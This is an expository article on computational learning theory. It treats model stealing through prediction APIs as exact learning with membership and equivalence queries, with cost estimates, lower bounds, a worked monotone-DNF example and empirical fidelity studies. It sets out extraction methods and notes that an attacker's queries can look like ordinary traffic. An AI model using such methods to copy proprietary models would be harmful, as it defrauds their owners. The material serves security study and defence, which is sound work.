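# Exact learning with membership and equivalence queries as a formal model of model stealing

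## Model theft stated as a learning problem

Exact learning is a part of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn and with what resources. A learner asks questions about an unknown function until it can state the function without error. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defined the kinds of question, and its definitions are still standard. Model stealing, also called model extraction, belongs to computer security. Someone who can send inputs to a trained machine-learning model, but cannot look inside it, uses the answers to build a copy. This problem is so similar to exact learning that a theorem about the learner often applies to the thief as well. However, the learner in many of these theorems may also submit a complete guess and receive a correction, which a seller of predictions has little reason to provide.

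### A lender's classifier

Suppose a lender uses a classifier to decide on loans. The classifier takes n yes/no features of an applicant, such as whether they missed a payment in the past year, draw a salary or have a guarantor, and returns one of two labels, approve or reject. The lender keeps the model on its own server, and brokers use it through a prediction interface (API), where they submit a profile, pay a fee and get the label back. One broker wants its own copy of the model instead of paying for each label.

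The classifier is a function f, called the *target*, from {0,1}ⁿ, the set of all n-bit strings, to {0,1}. The learner assumes that the target belongs to a set of functions called the *concept class*. The learner has to make some assumption of this kind. Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that if every label were a fresh coin toss, no amount of data would help to predict the next one. A concept class usually consists of all the functions that one type of formula or diagram can express, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

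Suppose the lender approves applicants who missed a payment only if they have a guarantor, and all other applicants only if they have a salary. A decision tree is a diagram that tests one feature at each branching point and has a label at each end point, or leaf. This rule makes a tree with four leaves. With n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion possible profiles, but four leaves cover them all because the rule ignores 37 of the features. Learning theory describes this with a *size* parameter s, the length of the target's shortest description in the chosen form. For a decision tree, s is the number of leaves in the smallest tree that computes the target. For a formula that joins several conditions with "or", it is the number of conditions.

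### Questions and guesses

In a *membership query*, the learner picks an input x and receives f(x). The name comes from treating the target as a set, here the set of approved profiles, and asking whether x is a member. In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits a *hypothesis* h, its current guess at the whole target. The answer is "yes" if h agrees with f on every input. Otherwise the learner receives a *counterexample*, an input on which h and f disagree. Angluin allows any counterexample to be returned, so a method counts as successful only if it works even with the least helpful ones.

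*Exact learning* means that the learner always halts with a hypothesis that agrees with the target on every input. Angluin contrasts this with *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner sees random labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, end with a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same distribution. Exact learning involves no distribution, so a profile that no applicant has counts as much as the most common one.

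Learning is *proper* if every hypothesis must belong to the concept class, and *improper* otherwise. This restriction can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Suppose the lender approves exactly one of the 2ⁿ profiles, and the learner may use only equivalence queries. If each hypothesis must also approve exactly one profile, an unhelpful teacher can answer every wrong guess by returning the guessed profile as the counterexample. Each query then eliminates only one candidate, and Angluin shows that the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. An improper learner can instead propose "reject everyone", which lies outside the class. This hypothesis is wrong only on the approved profile, so the counterexample reveals the target after a single query.

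A thief who only wants predictions does not need a proper copy. The broker does not care whether the stolen model is a tree, as long as it gives the same answers as the lender's model.

### The price of asking everything

A thief can steal a model without any learning theory by buying the label of every possible profile and storing the results in a table. This works for any concept class and uses no equivalence queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists Amazon's price at the time as $0.0001 per prediction. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 profiles, so the table costs about $105. For n = 40 it costs about $110 million. Each additional feature doubles the cost, so halving the price lets the thief afford exactly one more feature. The time required also doubles with each feature. At the roughly 100 milliseconds per query that Tramèr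 and colleagues measured on Amazon's service, a thief who sends queries one at a time needs 29 hours for 20 features and about 3,500 years for 40.

If the broker can assume nothing about the target, this is also the best possible attack, since one missing label leaves two functions that fit all the answers. The broker can save queries only by knowing that the target belongs to a restricted concept class. The usual standard for a worthwhile saving is that the number of queries be *polynomial in n and the target's size*, meaning that there is one fixed polynomial p such that the learner needs at most p(n, s) queries for every target of size s in the class. For n = 40 and a tree of 100 leaves, an algorithm that needs n²s queries would make 160,000 of them, which would cost $16 at Amazon's old price. A polynomial number of queries can still be expensive (n⁶ queries at n = 40 would cost about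 $410,000), but the cost no longer doubles with each added feature.

*Query complexity* is the number of queries a learner needs in the worst case over the concept class, regardless of how much it computes between them. A fast algorithm cannot make many queries, because each one takes time, but an algorithm that makes few queries can still be too slow to be practical. Servedio gives an example from PAC learning. Polynomially many random examples are enough to learn any Boolean circuit of polynomial size if the learner can search all such circuits for one that fits the examples, but nobody knows how to do that search efficiently in general.

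The distinction between queries and computation matters in practice for model theft. The lender sees every query and can charge for it or refuse it, but can't see the computation, which happens on the broker's own machines.

### What counts as a copy

The broker might want the lender's actual tree, branch for branch, but no number of labels can guarantee that, because a tree of six leaves that tests for the salary first can compute exactly the same approvals. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) make the same point about a common type of neural network in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, then dividing its outgoing weights by that constant, leaves the network's behavior unchanged. They therefore dismiss identical weights as a strawman and sort realistic attacks by three weaker goals.

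The most demanding goal of model theft is *functionally equivalent extraction*, which produces a copy that agrees with the target on every input. Learning theory calls this exact learning. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the copy and the target agree. *Task accuracy* is the share on which the copy gives the correct answer, whatever the target outputs. For the lender, the correct answer depends on whether the applicant would repay.

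A model's fidelity can be higher or lower than its accuracy. Suppose the lender's classifier is right about 90% of applicants. A copy with perfect fidelity on those applicants repeats all of its mistakes, so it is also right about 90%. Another model with the same accuracy could err on an entirely different tenth of the applicants, and it would then agree with the lender's classifier on only 80%. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would have a fidelity of 90%.

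Fidelity also depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues report agreement on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space. One of their copies, of a decision tree for spotting spam, matched the original on 100.00% of the uniform inputs but only 87.20% of the test data. Random combinations of features evidently look little like real email. A functionally equivalent copy would score 100% on any distribution, so a single fidelity figure, however high, cannot establish equivalence.

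The goal depends on the thief's motive. A broker who wants free predictions for ordinary applicants needs only an accurate model. A broker who plans to coach applicants past the lender's rule needs a copy that also reproduces the rule's mistakes, including those on rare profiles. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

The copying that AI laboratories complain of today aims at task accuracy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three other laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to improve their own models. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the copier redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which would be odd for someone trying to reproduce one fixed target exactly.

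### From learner to attacker

Tramèr and colleagues briefly connected model stealing to learning theory in 2016. Their most successful attacks relied on interfaces that returned more than a label. With this extra information, they copied a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree in 1,150 queries. But they observed that when an interface returns only class labels, the attacker is in the membership-query setting that theorists had studied for decades.

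*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) formally defines model theft as a learning problem. A server holds a secret function f\* from a public class F. The attacker knows F and asks for f\*'s labels on at most q inputs, choosing each input after seeing the earlier labels, then outputs a function f̂. The attack succeeds if the error of f̂ relative to f\*, under a measure fixed in advance, is at most ε. An *ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ* is one that succeeds with probability at least γ for every f\* in F, where the probability is over the attacker's random choices.

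The kind of extraction this definition describes depends on how error is measured. If error is the share of all 2ⁿ profiles on which f̂ and f\* disagree, then ε = 0 gives functionally equivalent extraction, but with ε = 0.01 and n = 40 a successful copy can mislabel up to about 11 billion profiles. If the measure weights profiles by how often real applicants have them, the definition describes fidelity. It does not cover task accuracy under either measure, because the experiment compares f̂ only with f\* and not with whether applicants actually repay.

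The definition corresponds to *query synthesis*, a branch of *active learning*, which studies learners that choose which inputs to have labelled. Some active learners may choose only among inputs drawn from the real distribution, which for the broker would mean the files of actual applicants. A query-synthesis learner can invent inputs, however improbable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that this is the right model for an attacker with no knowledge of the data, and they conclude that any query-synthesis learner yields an extraction attack with the same number of queries. The proof is almost trivial, since the attacker just runs the learner, but the result lets us price every such algorithm in dollars. In their experiments, about $0.09 worth of Amazon queries was enough to extract most of the linear classifiers they tried, as long as the server used no defence.

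| Learning theory | Model stealing |
| --- | --- |
| Learner | Attacker |
| Target | The deployed classifier |
| Concept class | The type of model that the attacker takes the classifier to be |
| Hypothesis | The attacker's working copy |
| Membership query | One API call that returns only a label |
| Equivalence query | No counterpart in an ordinary interface |
| Counterexample | An input on which copy and classifier disagree, which the attacker has to find alone |
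| Exact learning | Functionally equivalent extraction |
| Proper learning | A copy of the same model type as the original |
| Query complexity | The number of API calls in the worst case, and so the bill |

Two rows of the table depend on assumptions about the service. The first is that the attacker knows the concept class. This was not guaranteed in 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues found that Google did not specify which training algorithm its service used. The second is that the interface accepts any string of n bits, since otherwise an API call is not a full membership query. The broker has a weaker kind of query if the lender rejects impossible profiles, or if it computes the features from raw application forms by an undisclosed method.

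The empty row for equivalence queries is a more serious problem. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention these queries but leave them out of their definition because no API they looked at supported them. They are surely right about the market, since the lender would have to accept a suspected copy of its own model and return an applicant whom the copy classifies differently. But many of the best-known efficient algorithms for exact learning, including those for decision trees and finite automata, use both kinds of query, so an attacker cannot simply run them against an ordinary prediction API.

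## Why neither kind of query is enough alone

Suppose again that the lender approves exactly one of the 2ⁿ profiles, but the broker can make only membership queries. Finding that profile is like guessing a password, because each "reject" rules out only the profile just submitted.

Angluin proves that no way of choosing queries avoids this. The proof uses an *adversary* who answers in the lender's place without choosing the approved profile in advance. The adversary keeps a list of all 2ⁿ candidates, answers "reject" to every query and crosses off the queried profile. While two or more candidates remain, they all fit every answer so far, so a broker who stops and names one may be wrong. Each query removes at most one candidate, so the broker needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The adversary's answers are all correct for any profile still on the list. For every fixed method of asking, there is therefore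 a real classifier, with one approved profile, that forces the method to make 2ⁿ − 1 queries, only one fewer than querying every profile.

Trying profiles in random order doesn't help much. On average the broker finds the right one about halfway through. With 40 features and $1,000 to spend at Amazon's old price, the broker has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of finding it.

No lender has a rule like this, but many concept classes contain such functions. A decision tree with only n + 1 leaves can test n features one after another and reject at the first mismatch. So no method can exactly learn every tree of n + 1 leaves from polynomially many membership queries. Approximate copies are easier to learn. A broker who guesses "reject everyone" without any queries agrees with the lender on all profiles but one, and Angluin shows that the number of random examples needed to PAC-learn this class grows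 only linearly with n.

### Rules with a common core

Angluin's Lemma 1 extends the argument to classifiers that approve many profiles. Suppose a concept class contains N different sets L₁, …, L_N, and every two of them have the same intersection, called the core. Then any method that exactly identifies each of these sets using membership queries and equivalence queries that return only yes or no, without a counterexample, needs at least N − 1 queries in the worst case. For the single secret profile, the core is empty and N = 2ⁿ.

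The adversary now answers "approve" for inputs in the core and "reject" for all others. "Approve" eliminates no candidates, because every candidate contains the core. An input outside the core belongs to at most one candidate, so "reject" eliminates at most one. The adversary answers every yes/no equivalence query with "no", which also eliminates at most one.

For example, suppose the lender approves everyone who has both a salary and a guarantor, plus one secret profile among the rest. A broker who knows the salary-and-guarantor rule can already label every profile but one correctly. With n = 40, finding that exception can still take about 825 billion queries, because it could be any of the three quarters of profiles that lack a salary or a guarantor.

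Lemma 2 covers ordinary equivalence queries, which do return counterexamples. If the core is not a permitted hypothesis, the learner still needs N − 1 queries, even if it can also make membership queries. Every hypothesis it submits differs from the core on some input, and the adversary returns such an input, which eliminates at most one candidate. If the core is a permitted hypothesis, the learner can submit it and finish at once, because any counterexample belongs to only one of the N sets and so identifies the target. This is why the guess "reject everyone" worked on the secret profile.

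### Halving the candidates

Equivalence queries alone are enough to learn any finite class with few queries, if the learner may submit any function and we ignore computation time. The learner keeps a list of all functions in the class that fit the counterexamples so far and submits their *majority vote*, the hypothesis that approves an input if more than half of the listed functions approve it. A counterexample is an input on which the majority was wrong, so it removes at least half of the list. If the class has N functions, the learner needs at most log₂ N queries.

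This number is often small. There are fewer than 2⁸²⁵ decision trees with 100 leaves over 40 features, counting every shape and every way of labelling it, so 824 equivalence queries are enough to identify any of them. But the learner would have to poll a list of trees, and the number of trees on it could have more than 240 digits. Angluin calls a direct implementation of the strategy infeasible for most domains.

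In some exceptional cases, the learner can compute the majority vote without a list. Suppose the lender imposes several requirements, and an applicant can meet each one in at most k ways, as in "has a salary or has a guarantor". Logicians call the combined rule a *k-CNF formula*. At most (2n + 1)ᵏ such requirements exist, which is 6,561 for n = 40 and k = 2. The learner starts with a hypothesis that imposes all of them and so approves nobody. Each counterexample is a profile that the lender approves and the hypothesis rejects, and the learner deletes every requirement that this profile fails. Each counterexample removes at least one requirement, so 6,561 equivalence queries are always enough.

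The hypothesis in this method is always the majority vote of the candidate rules. If a profile meets all the remaining requirements, every candidate approves it. If it fails some remaining requirement c, then for every candidate that approves it, adding c gives another candidate that rejects it, so the approving candidates can't be a majority.

Participants in a 1987 Santa Cruz seminar devised a class that shows how much the permitted hypotheses matter. Its inputs are z₁, z₂, x₁, …, x_N and y₁, …, y_N. The concept C_j contains z₁, x_j and every y except y_j. Angluin shows that a proper learner needs N − 1 queries, even if it can also ask whether a submitted set contains the target, lies inside it, overlaps it, or together with it covers all inputs. An improper learner can instead submit the majority vote of the concepts, which for N above 2 contains only z₁ and all the y's. This hypothesis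 is wrong only on x_j and y_j, and either counterexample reveals j, so the learner needs just one equivalence query.

### Approximate fingerprints

The majority vote may be hard to compute, and it may have no short description in the form that hypotheses must take. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that for several important classes, the restriction on form and length is enough to prevent the learner from succeeding, however much computing power it has.

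The proof uses *approximate fingerprints*. Given a set T of possible targets, a hypothesis h has an α-approximate fingerprint if, for some input w, fewer than a fraction α of the targets in T give w the same label as h does. When the learner submits h, the adversary returns w as the counterexample. This eliminates only the targets that agree with h on w, of which there are fewer than α|T|. If every permitted hypothesis has such a fingerprint, the learner needs roughly 1/α queries to narrow T down to one target. A class has the approximate fingerprint property if, for every polynomial q, there are sets of targets with polynomial-size descriptions such that every hypothesis of size up to q(n) has a 1/q(n)-approximate fingerprint. No algorithm can then learn the class with polynomially many equivalence queries of polynomial size.

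One class with this property is the set of formulas in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of *terms*, and each term is an AND of features or negated features, as in "has a salary and a guarantor, or owns a home and has not missed a payment". Angluin's proof works for all sufficiently large n, and a numerical example illustrates it. Suppose there are 10,000 features and T consists of every formula with 40 different terms of six features each, without negations. The learner may submit any DNF formula of up to 1,000 terms, with or without negations.

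Suppose first that some term of the hypothesis contains fewer than 100 unnegated features. The adversary returns the profile with 1s on those features and 0s elsewhere, which the hypothesis approves. A target approves it only if all six features of one of its terms are among those features. The share of possible terms that meet this condition is below (1/100)⁶, or one in a trillion. Each target has 40 terms, so fewer than one target in 25 billion agrees with the hypothesis on this profile.

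Now suppose that every term of the hypothesis has at least 100 unnegated features. Then some feature must occur in at least 1% of the terms, and setting it to 0 makes all those terms false. The adversary repeats this on the remaining terms. After at most 688 steps, none of the 1,000 terms remains, so the hypothesis rejects the profile with 0s on the chosen features and 1s elsewhere. A target rejects this profile only if each of its 40 terms contains one of the chosen features, which is true of fewer than one target in a quadrillion.

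Either way, the counterexample eliminates fewer than one target in 25 billion, so the learner needs about 25 billion equivalence queries to learn a formula that mentions at most 240 features. The majority-vote strategy would need at most about 2,650 for the same set of targets. Angluin uses more terms and longer ones to make the number of equivalence queries the proper learner needs grow faster than any given polynomial in n.

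Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues later showed in *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) that a proper learner of DNF formulas needs about 2^√n equivalence queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and gave an algorithm that achieves this bound. This is far fewer than 2ⁿ queries but still far from polynomial.

Angluin's 1990 paper proves the same negative result for finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time. It also reports a proof by Hancock for decision trees, which holds even when the learner may submit DNF formulas as hypotheses. These results require no unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but they depend heavily on the form of the hypotheses. Angluin stresses that they do not rule out efficient PAC learning of the same classes.

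### Learning a monotone formula with both queries

All the targets in the DNF proof were *monotone*, meaning they had no negations. In lending terms, an extra 1 in the profile can never turn an approval into a rejection. So equivalence queries alone are not enough even for monotone DNF formulas, if hypotheses must be DNF formulas of reasonable size. But the problem becomes easy when the learner can also make membership queries. Angluin's 1988 algorithm, adapted from one by Valiant, learns any monotone DNF formula with m terms on n features using at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. For the targets with 40 terms and 10,000 features, that is 41 equivalence queries and 400,000 membership queries instead of 25 billion equivalence queries.

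The algorithm starts with the hypothesis "reject everyone" and finds the terms one at a time:

1. Submit the hypothesis in an equivalence query. If the answer is "yes", stop.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample and go through its 1s in order. Change each to 0 and make a membership query. If the lender still approves the profile, leave the 0 in place. If not, restore the 1.
3. The 1s that remain are the features of one term. Add this term to the hypothesis and return to step 1.

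Suppose the target is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) over five features, and the teacher returns 11101 as the first counterexample and 00111 as the second.

| Query | Submitted | Answer | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence 1 | reject everyone | no, 11101 | some term uses only x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₅ |
| Membership 1 | 01101 | reject | keep x₁ |
| Membership 2 | 10101 | reject | keep x₂ |
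| Membership 3 | 11001 | approve | drop x₃ |
| Membership 4 | 11000 | approve | drop x₅, add the term x₁x₂ |
| Equivalence 2 | x₁x₂ | no, 00111 | another term uses only x₃, x₄ and x₅ |
| Membership 5 | 00011 | reject | keep x₃ |
| Membership 6 | 00101 | reject | keep x₄ |
| Membership 7 | 00110 | approve | drop x₅, add the term x₃x₄ |
| Equivalence 3 | x₁x₂ OR x₃x₄ | yes | stop |

The learner used three equivalence queries, exactly m + 1, and seven membership queries, against a limit of mn = 10.

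The method works because the hypothesis contains only terms that guarantee approval. It therefore never wrongly approves a profile, so every counterexample is a profile that the lender approves but the hypothesis rejects. One pass through the 1s is enough, since a feature that could not be removed earlier still cannot be removed after others have gone. The resulting term is new because the counterexample satisfies it but satisfies none of the terms already in the hypothesis. Each round therefore finds one more of the target's m terms, using one equivalence query and at most n membership queries.

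Servedio describes the second step as "walking down the hypercube" and explains why learners that see only random examples gain little from the absence of negations. A negation can be replaced with an extra feature, such as "has no salary" alongside "has a salary". Doing this for every feature turns any DNF formula over n features into a monotone one over 2n. Random examples of the original formula then become random examples of the monotone one, so an efficient learner for monotone formulas would also learn all DNF formulas. This reduction fails for learners with membership queries, because they can ask about a profile that both has and lacks a salary, for which the original formula has no label.

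*Randomly Fallible Teachers* presents a version of the algorithm that learns monotone formulas exactly even if half of the membership queries are expected to go unanswered. The expected number of queries rises to the order of mn².

Negations are a more serious difficulty. In a monotone formula, the learner can test whether a set of features guarantees approval with a single membership query. It submits the profile with only those features, and if the lender approves it, adding more 1s cannot reverse the decision. With negations, an added 1 can turn an approval into a rejection, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for general DNF formulas even with both kinds of query. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) recounts two earlier results for formulas with k terms. Valiant's original method uses only equivalence queries and takes time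 of order nᵏ. It is improper because it rewrites the formula as a k-CNF. Blum and Rudich used both kinds of query to reduce the time to a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. For n = 40 and k = 10, nᵏ is about 10¹⁶ and 2ᵏ is 1,024.

### Equivalence queries without counterexamples

Angluin's Theorem 2 shows that if the lender checks any copy the broker submits but answers only "yes" or "no", learning monotone formulas again takes exponentially many queries, even when the broker can request the label of any input.

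The proof uses 2n features in n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). The lender's formula has n terms that each approve anyone with both features of one pair, plus a last term that contains exactly one feature from each pair. The broker knows all of this except which feature from each pair is in the last term, so there are 2ⁿ candidate formulas. Each possible last term adds exactly one profile to those already approved. It is the profile with only that term's features, because any further feature would complete a pair. The candidates therefore share a core, and each also approves one profile of its own. By Lemma 1, the broker needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, in any mixture of membership queries and yes/no equivalence queries.

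With 40 features, or 20 pairs, that is 1,048,575 queries. If the lender charged Amazon's old price for both kinds of query, they would cost about $105, far less than the $110 million for the full table. But the cost doubles with every added pair and reaches $110 million at 80 features.

One ordinary equivalence query solves the same problem. The broker submits the n known terms, and the only possible counterexample is the one extra profile, whose 1s mark the features in the missing term.

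With membership queries alone, the broker can find the first term of any monotone formula that approves someone. The lender must approve the profile with all 1s, so the broker can start there and change 1s to 0s one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the profile approved. To find the next term, the broker needs a profile that the lender approves and the current copy rejects. If an equivalence query returns only "no", without a counterexample, the broker knows that such a profile exists but still has to search for it among exponentially many.

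## What an attacker can use in place of an equivalence query

A broker that suspects its copy is wrong can look for a counterexample among real applicants. It takes profiles from its own files, buys the lender's label for each, and compares these labels with the copy's. Any disagreement is a counterexample, and the learning algorithm continues as if a teacher had returned it. If all the labels match, the broker treats the equivalence query as answered "yes" and stops.

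Angluin proposed this substitute for learning from human experts, who can classify single cases but may not be able to confirm a whole theory. She notes that Knobe and Knobe had already used random testing in a 1976 method for learning grammars. The substitute requires only ordinary labels from the lender. Even a cooperative lender might struggle to answer an equivalence query correctly. Jagielski and colleagues show that comparing two neural networks on every input is NP-hard in general.

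### How many applicants to test

Let D be the distribution that the profiles come from, ε the largest share of disagreement the broker will tolerate, and δ the chance of failure it will accept. To test its i-th hypothesis, the broker draws this many independent profiles from D:

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

If the hypothesis disagrees with the lender on more than a fraction ε of D, a single draw misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε, and all qᵢ draws miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^(qᵢ). Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this probability is at most e^(−εqᵢ), which is at most δ/2ⁱ by the choice of qᵢ.

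The broker fails if it accepts a bad hypothesis in any of its tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the *union bound*), so the broker fails with probability at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. The term i ln 2 is needed because the broker doesn't know in advance how many hypotheses it will test. If it knew it would test at most ten, it could allow each test a failure probability of δ/10.

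With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| Test | Profiles to draw | Limit on the chance of accepting a bad copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 369 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 439 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 647 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 993 | 0.005% |
| All ten | 6,813 | 5% |

At Amazon's old price, the ten tests cost 68 cents. They usually cost less, because the broker can stop a test at the first disagreement. If a copy is wrong on 10% of applicants, the first disagreement comes after about ten draws on average. Only the hypothesis that the broker finally accepts requires the full number of draws. The broker must make new draws for each test, because the learner has already corrected its hypothesis to fit the earlier counterexamples.

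Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra draws than increasing accuracy. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% adds about 230 draws to each test, while reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of draws in each test by ten.

The broker may not have to buy extra labels for these tests, because each real applicant it submits in the course of business is a random example from the distribution it cares about. The lender also sees nothing unusual. At 50 applicants a day, the broker would collect 6,813 labels in about 136 days, assuming that the applicants are independent and that neither the mix of applicants nor the lender's model changes during that time.

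### From exact learning to PAC learning

Gourdeau (2023) states the resulting theorem in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, which is that every concept class a learner can efficiently learn exactly with membership and equivalence queries is also efficiently PAC learnable with random examples and membership queries. The guarantee holds for every distribution D, and the learner doesn't need to know D. The hypotheses can lie outside the concept class, but the learner must be able to compute their labels quickly because it compares them with the target's labels on every draw.

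If the original algorithm makes E equivalence queries, the simulation needs roughly (1/ε)(E ln(1/δ) + 0.35E²) random draws, which is still polynomial. For a monotone DNF formula with 40 terms and 10,000 features, simulating the 41 equivalence queries takes about 72,000 draws at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The attack costs about $47, including its 400,000 membership queries. Gourdeau notes that nobody knows whether monotone DNF formulas are PAC learnable from random examples alone, so the attack may need the membership queries.

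The converse of the theorem is false. A rule that approves only one secret profile can take 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries to copy exactly, but it is easy to approximate under any D. The broker submits 300 random profiles drawn from D. If the lender approves one, the broker has found the secret profile; otherwise, the broker uses "reject everyone" as its copy. If the secret profile made up more than 1% of applicants, 300 draws would miss it less than 5% of the time.

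One true equivalence query is enough here if "reject everyone" is a permitted hypothesis. But the converse can fail even without restrictions on hypotheses, as Gourdeau's discussion of threshold functions shows. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose income is at least some secret real number. The broker can set its cutoff at the lowest approved income among 300 random applicants. With 95% confidence, its error will be at most 1%. No finite number of queries of either kind guarantees an exact copy, because an unhelpful teacher can always leave an interval of possible cutoffs. This failure is harmless to a thief in practice. If incomes are whole cents up to $1 million, a binary search finds the cutoff in 27 membership queries.

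### What sampling leaves unseen

The simulated query can miss an entire term of the lender's rule. Suppose the lender approves applicants who satisfy (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), with five features in all, and only 0.5% of applicants qualify through the second term alone. The broker has found the first term and tests it as its second hypothesis. With 439 draws, it has an 11% chance of seeing none of these applicants and accepting a copy without the second term.

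This copy meets the broker's standard because it agrees with the lender on 99.5% of applicants. But it is wrong on 6 of the 32 possible profiles, so its fidelity on uniformly drawn profiles is 81%. In the other 89% of cases, the broker finds the second term and ends with an exact copy. The broker cannot tell from its tests whether its copy is exact.

Drawing the profiles uniformly from {0,1}ⁿ doesn't solve the problem, because a copy with low uniform error can still be wrong about real applicants. Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention uniform error as a measure for attackers who invent their own queries. But if there are a million real applicants and 1.1 trillion possible profiles, a copy could misjudge every applicant and still have a uniform error below one in a million. The broker can limit both kinds of error by drawing each profile from the real applicants or from the uniform distribution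 with equal chance. If the copy's error on this mixture is at most ε, its error on each part is at most 2ε, so reaching the same accuracy on both takes about twice as many draws.

Sampling is not a practical way to get an exact result either. To rule out even one wrong profile among the 2⁴⁰, the broker would need ε below 2⁻⁴⁰. The first test alone would then take about four trillion draws, nearly four times the number of entries in the full table. For a few classes, such as finite automata with a known maximum number of states, a finite list of well-chosen test inputs can replace the random draws and make the result exact.

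Attackers often lack the right distribution. In *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), the attacker cannot access the distribution of the victim's training data and queries with inputs from a proxy, but success is measured by agreement on the victim's held-out test set. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found attackers using the original kind of data, unrelated images, or no real images at all. A PAC guarantee under the proxy carries over only as far as the two distributions overlap. If no input is more than c times as common in the real distribution as in the proxy, an error of ε becomes at most cε. If some real inputs never occur in the proxy, no such c exists. Servedio compares this change of distribution to an animal learning which plants to eat in the savannah and then finding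 itself in a rain forest.

A broker who coaches applicants changes the distribution of profiles, so its copy must match the lender's decisions both on real profiles and on those an applicant could reach by changing up to ρ features. Gourdeau studies this stricter goal for rules as simple as an AND of unnegated features. When profiles are uniformly distributed, the number of random examples needed grows at least in proportion to 2^ρ, and it still grows exponentially if the broker can also make membership queries on profiles near those examples. Unrestricted membership queries avoid this growth because such a rule has only one term, which the monotone learner can find in n queries starting from the all-1s profile. At least for such rules, a lender can therefore make coaching much harder by refusing unrealistic profiles.

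### Copies on and off the natural distribution

Neural networks show the same dependence on the distribution. Jagielski and colleagues measured it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained a target network, used it to label a dataset and trained copies on those labels. One random seed set the initial weights and another set the batches of training data. The copies shared both seeds with the target, only one of them, or neither, with ten runs per setting.

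The researchers then measured agreement on ordinary test pictures, adversarial examples, and uniformly random pixels. The adversarial examples were test pictures altered by up to 25 of 255 brightness levels per pixel to mislead the target.

| Inputs | Same weights and batches | Same batches only | Same starting weights only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
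| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

The paper describes these figures both as agreement among the ten copies and as fidelity to the target. Either way, agreement is far lower on random pixels than on test pictures. Matching both seeds raises it by only 0.3 points on test pictures, but by more than five points on the other inputs. If two copies trained on the same labels disagree about an input, those labels did not determine the answer, so the labels the attacker bought evidently determine much less of the copy's behaviour on these other inputs, and chance determines more.

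Even a copy that agrees with the target on 93.4% of pictures would fail a simulated equivalence query almost at once, since the attacker would find a disagreement after about 15 test pictures on average. Using that disagreement is difficult because ordinary neural-network training does not guarantee that a bounded number of corrections will produce an equivalent copy.

Copies were also imperfect in more recent measurements on natural data. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that networks trained to imitate a teacher of the same design had test fidelity below 100% at every training set size tested. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on a defence against copying, reports that without the defence, copies agreed with the original model 83% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

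In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) compared a copy with its target on and off the natural distribution. The target was a public image model with a small set of added weights (a LoRA) that specialises it for one task. They built the copy on a different public model and trained it on the target's own training data, to get as close to a perfect theft as they could. On both tasks tested, bird species and indoor scenes, the copy's predictions were closer to the target's on held-out test pictures than on general web images. They argue that this is probably because each model keeps some behaviour from the public model it was built on. They measured the gap as cross-entropy, a distance between predicted probabilities, so the result supports the direction of Jagielski's finding but not its size.

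High fidelity on natural data can also hide disagreement about individuals. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) used each of two attacks to steal one copy per dataset. They made 5,000 variants of each copy at each of ten settings by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. On the task of predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, fidelity stayed above 91% under one of the attacks. But even at the mildest settings, between 20% and 74% of people received a different label from at least one variant.

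That range probably overstates the problem, because it includes every person for whom even one of the 5,000 variants disagrees. The largest disagreement between the stolen copy and any single variant is more informative, and it was 8% to 10% on the same task. The variants are also slightly altered versions of one stolen copy, so they don't directly show how much two independently stolen copies would differ. But even a disagreement of 8% to 10% would mean that a broker's choice among similar-looking copies could decide the outcome for up to one applicant in ten.

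### Complaints as counterexamples

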